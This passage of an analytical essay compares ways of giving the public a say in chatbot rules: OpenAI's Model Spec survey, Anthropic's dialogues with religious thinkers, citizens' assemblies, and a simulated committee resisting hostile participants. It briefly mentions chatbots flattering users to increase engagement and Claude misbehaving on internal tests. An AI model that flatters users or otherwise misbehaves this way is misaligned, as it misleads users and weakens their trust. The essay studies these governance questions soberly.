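The participants had ranked answers to prompts but had not commented on the Model Spec itself. To compare their views with the document, OpenAI gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers by how well they followed it. OpenAI reports that people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

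The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. As OpenAI points out, the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have favoured answers that people like even where the document doesn't call for them. The document is also open to interpretation, and a different model might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI chose the prompts too, and more prompts about politics and erotica would probably have lowered the figure.

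OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the participants' judgements and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought the ranker closer to the participants. The automated method can handle far more people, but it missed some subtleties, such as a point about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the researcher noticed in one conversation.

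OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that a participant could not see in a single conversation. The research team kept rewriting the proposals during this review, and the participants never saw the final versions. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may therefore not match what they meant. The participants had already judged up to 20 prompts each, so voting on a page of draft wording would have been a small additional task.

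One of the changes OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new text allows political content written for a broad audience and adds that this applies to any topic, politician or party. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains almost the same sentence. A user can, for example, have the model write a speech on why a particular candidate is the best choice. The new sentence is clearer than the old one, but the principle is much the same.

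OpenAI did not do what many participants wanted on two other points. They favoured letting models write political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the danger of individually targeted persuasion on a large scale. They also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says OpenAI postponed this until it had done more research and product work. Two months later, the Model Spec still banned tailored persuasion and restricted erotica.

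The ban applies even when people ask the model to persuade them. In an example from the October document, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring them to him. Otherwise, OpenAI explains, anyone could get around the ban by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

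This is a good reason to overrule the participants, because they judged one conversation at a time and much of the harm from targeted propaganda would fall on people outside the conversation. But no user or business can override the ban, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that nobody can opt out of, even though being unable to opt out strengthens users' claim to a say. Postponing the decision on erotica raises a different problem, because without a deadline a postponement can become a refusal that the company never has to defend.

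OpenAI set the questions in this process, although participants could write their own criteria for judging answers. Only OpenAI could reject the results, and it explained its main rejections although it didn't have to. Outsiders can check how it interpreted the participants' wishes because it published the data, but they can't inspect its internal review. The process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and OpenAI has been more open about it than Meta has been about how it used its forums.

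OpenAI does not appear to have announced a second survey of this kind. In March 2026, it said it was still investing in collective alignment and described public feedback as one of several things that lead to changes. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, introduced a version reorganised around five values, including honesty and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, but this does not establish whether the sentence on political content was kept.

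The 2025 document states that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behaviour takes shape. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a narrower division of control, in which OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work. Recipients have no part in this arrangement.

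### Anthropic's dialogues with religious and other thinkers

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes several months of discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company wanted to learn how people form good character and how character holds up under pressure. It says that the discussions might influence Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviour it tests for, but that it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition.

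Scholars of neuroscience and character had talked about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, and this idea led to an experiment. Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before actions with serious consequences. When the researchers built the tool into the way Claude made decisions, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests. They don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

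This result is useful, but it is about how to make a model keep to its values, not which values it should have. The tool would presumably work just as well with commitments the participants disliked. Someone could attend every session and still have no influence over whether Claude corrects the mother.

Anthropic chose the participants for what they had studied and practised, not as a random sample of the public. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Greg Cootsona, who runs an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, received an email. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, was found through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. Such people can suggest considerations that a survey of 1,000 people would miss, but they can't tell Anthropic how many people share a view, even within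 their own religion, since believers often disagree with their clergy.

Green and Cootsona thought the company was sincere. Cootsona remembers staff saying the questions had become too big for them to answer alone. Green rejected the charge of "ethics washing", arguing that religious thinkers would soon notice insincerity and the company would suffer for it. But he said that some sessions were awkward, and that people in his own meeting wondered what to do with what they had heard.

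Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts that sincerity is the right test and would judge companies by their actions and by what their business model rewards. She also worries that religious language around AI can encourage tribal loyalty and help leaders inspire obedience. Her first point is stronger here because Green's evidence is about the motives of the people in the room, and well-meaning staff can still reject a suggestion that would drive customers away.

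Anthropic's participants could change the subject more freely than OpenAI's because they were taking part in conversations. In other respects, they had less assurance about how their input would be used. Anthropic decides what to use, and it has promised to share what it learns, but not to list the suggestions it rejects or explain why it rejects them. It plans to talk next to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, which would broaden the advice it receives without giving the advisers more power.

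### An assembly that no developer controls

Some political theorists want to move part of the decision outside the companies. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that a randomly selected group of citizens can study a public question, debate it and reach a legitimate conclusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* credits ideas like hers with inspiring AI companies to fund research on democracy.

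*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The paper is about how fast companies should develop AI, but its argument for independence also applies to decisions about how a chatbot should behave.

Landemore and Tang start from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that development should slow down. They compare the companies to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will go after a hare if he expects the others to leave. The hunters therefore need assurance that the others will stay. Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators inspect their systems, but Landemore and Tang answer that evaluators whom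 a company engages to apply its own limits cannot reassure its rivals or a foreign government.

The same objection applies to a company that hires its own panel, writes the questions and reports the answers. Whether an independent assembly could change how chatbots behave depends on the companies' incentives. Suppose an assembly asked them all to make their models flatter people less. If each company were willing to do this as long as its rivals did too, an assembly that everyone trusted to report on compliance might be enough. But if a company could win users through flattery whatever its rivals did, it would have a reason to break the agreement even if it trusted them to keep it, and only something like a law could make it comply.

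In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a broader plan for a global public constitution for AI, in three stages. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft together online, with AI moderators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

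She advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme and says it led to far less than the company's reach would allow. She also objects that Anthropic wrote Claude's 2026 constitution without asking the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude.

Landemore accepts that the first stage has a weakness, because the companies would own the chatbots that collected and summarised everyone's answers. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries, and she worries that a draft written by such models would reflect one narrow culture. The draft would also leave out people who don't use chatbots. She argues that an imperfect draft is still better than none, because many early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. The comparison supports her only if the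 later stages happen, and the companies would have little reason to pay for them once they had a draft they liked. She suggests that the United Nations convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the process.

Even the finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite against those who break it. A company could reject the constitution, but doing so would damage its reputation and might limit its access to joint research or chip supplies. This is more pressure than any company faces after ignoring its own survey, but it does not give the public the power to decide.

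An assembly could not rule on every prompt. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests two tasks that are more practical, setting limits in advance and reviewing afterwards whether institutions kept within accepted norms. For example, an assembly might decide that chatbots should correct false medical beliefs when a child is at risk. It could leave the wording to the developer and examine a sample of replies a year later.

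### Living constitutions for national models

Beltoft and colleagues propose a permanent process, rather than a single event, for national models supported by a government or public programme, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would suggest provisions and challenge existing ones, and a joint committee of citizens and developers would decide. The paper places the citizens' suggestions on the tokenism part of Arnstein's ladder because the committee has the authority to decide. Each group would hold half the committee's seats, so neither could outvote the other, which makes the committee a partnership.

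The committee would decide which provisions count as settled, contested or open. The main example of an open provision is a conflict between countries' laws. To have a provision marked as contested, someone must show that the disagreement persists after an informed discussion, that it belongs to an identifiable group, and that it is about values. Whether vaccines cause autism could never qualify, because evidence settles it. Whether a chatbot should correct a parent who didn't ask could qualify if, for instance, a parents' association took one side. A view held by many unconnected people would be less likely to qualify.

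The people who draft the main version of a contested provision would also draft the minority version, since a separate group might weaken it by writing it badly. Outsiders could see from the record which groups had lost at each revision. If the same group lost every time, outsiders would have grounds to suspect that somebody had captured the process.

The researchers' simulation of hostile citizens gave developers 25 of the 50 committee seats and had citizens propose 20 new rules in each of 100 rounds. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless, and the process counted as robust if at least 95% of runs passed. It stayed robust with up to 55% hostile citizens when they all proposed harmful rules, up to 80% when they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and up to 65% when the two tactics were evenly mixed.

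Flooding did damage by keeping the committee busy. Under flooding, an average of only 40% of harmless proposals got into the document, compared with 67% when hostile citizens proposed harmful rules. There was a backlog of 465 items even when nobody was hostile, because the committee could handle only 20 items per round and the new proposals alone used up that capacity.

The tolerance of harmful proposals depends heavily on the assumption that all 25 developers are honest. In the simulation, an honest member votes for a harmful rule by mistake 15% of the time, while a hostile member votes for it 95% of the time. A rule needs 25 votes to pass, so whether it does depends on:

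average votes for a harmful rule = 0.95 × hostile members + 0.15 × honest members

The formula can be applied to committees that the simulation did not report separately:

| Committee of 50 | Hostile members, on average | Votes for a harmful rule, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 honest developers and 25 citizens, with 55% of citizens hostile | 13.75 | 18.5 |
| 50 citizens and no developers, with 55% of citizens hostile | 27.5 | 29.5 |
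| 25 dishonest developers and 25 honest citizens | 25 | 27.5 |

A harmful rule usually fails when the developers are honest, but the same proportion of hostile citizens is enough to pass it without them. In the last row, every citizen is honest and the harmful rule still passes because the developers are dishonest. A harmless rule would get only about 22.5 votes from that committee and would usually fail.

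The simulation's results show the same dependence. When at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile and used a mix of tactics, the typical share of harmless rules in the document was zero if developers held a quarter of the seats, 58% if they held half, and 100% if they held three-quarters. Beltoft and colleagues recognise that giving developers more seats takes power from citizens. The simulation assumes that developers are honest, so its figures for committees dominated by developers are not evidence that developers should dominate.

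### Capture by the public and capture by developers

The simulation also labels every rule as harmful or harmless in advance. In practice, people can disagree about correcting the mother without attacking the process, and a developer could easily describe a proposal it dislikes as hostile. Real capture by the public would look more like an organised minority pushing its own view, or a majority voting to treat an unpopular group badly.

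Random selection is a strong defence against an organised minority. In a country with 5 million adults, a campaign with 5,000 supporters makes up 0.1% of adults and would win a seat on a 25-member citizen panel in about one draw in 40. Open channels are much more vulnerable. If each supporter filed one claim, a committee that handled 20 a round would need 250 rounds. A process that lets anyone submit proposals should therefore let a random sample decide which ones go forward. Random selection does not protect against a prejudiced majority. That requires limits on the panel's power, such as basic rights it can't vote away.

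Of the two dangers, capture by developers is more likely in the near future and harder to detect. It requires no campaign, because developers' staff currently write the specification, approve it, train the model and report on how well it worked. It can also happen without anyone being dishonest. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot longer has a reason to see a little flattery as friendliness, and allowing it would look like an ordinary product decision. The public could not easily notice that decision, whereas everyone could read a bad rule that a public committee had adopted.

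Either side could make the worst mistakes, however, and some mistakes would do more harm than others, which is a reason to divide the power differently for different rules. If a public panel decided that chatbots should add a one-sentence correction to emails like the mother's, and parents then stopped using the chatbots, the panel could reverse its decision a few months later, so a developer could safely accept binding decisions on defaults like this. A rule that made it easier to build a biological weapon could do harm that no later vote would undo, so specialists should be able to block it, provided they explain their decision as fully as they can without revealing dangerous details.

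A developer can take back the binding power it gives a panel unless a contract or law prevents this. Even a panel with binding power over the written rules doesn't control how the model is trained. Beltoft and colleagues assume that a developer can reliably make a model follow a written document, but the experiments with public constitutions give reason to doubt this. The panel would need its own evaluators, with enough access to test whether the finished model follows the rules the panel adopted.
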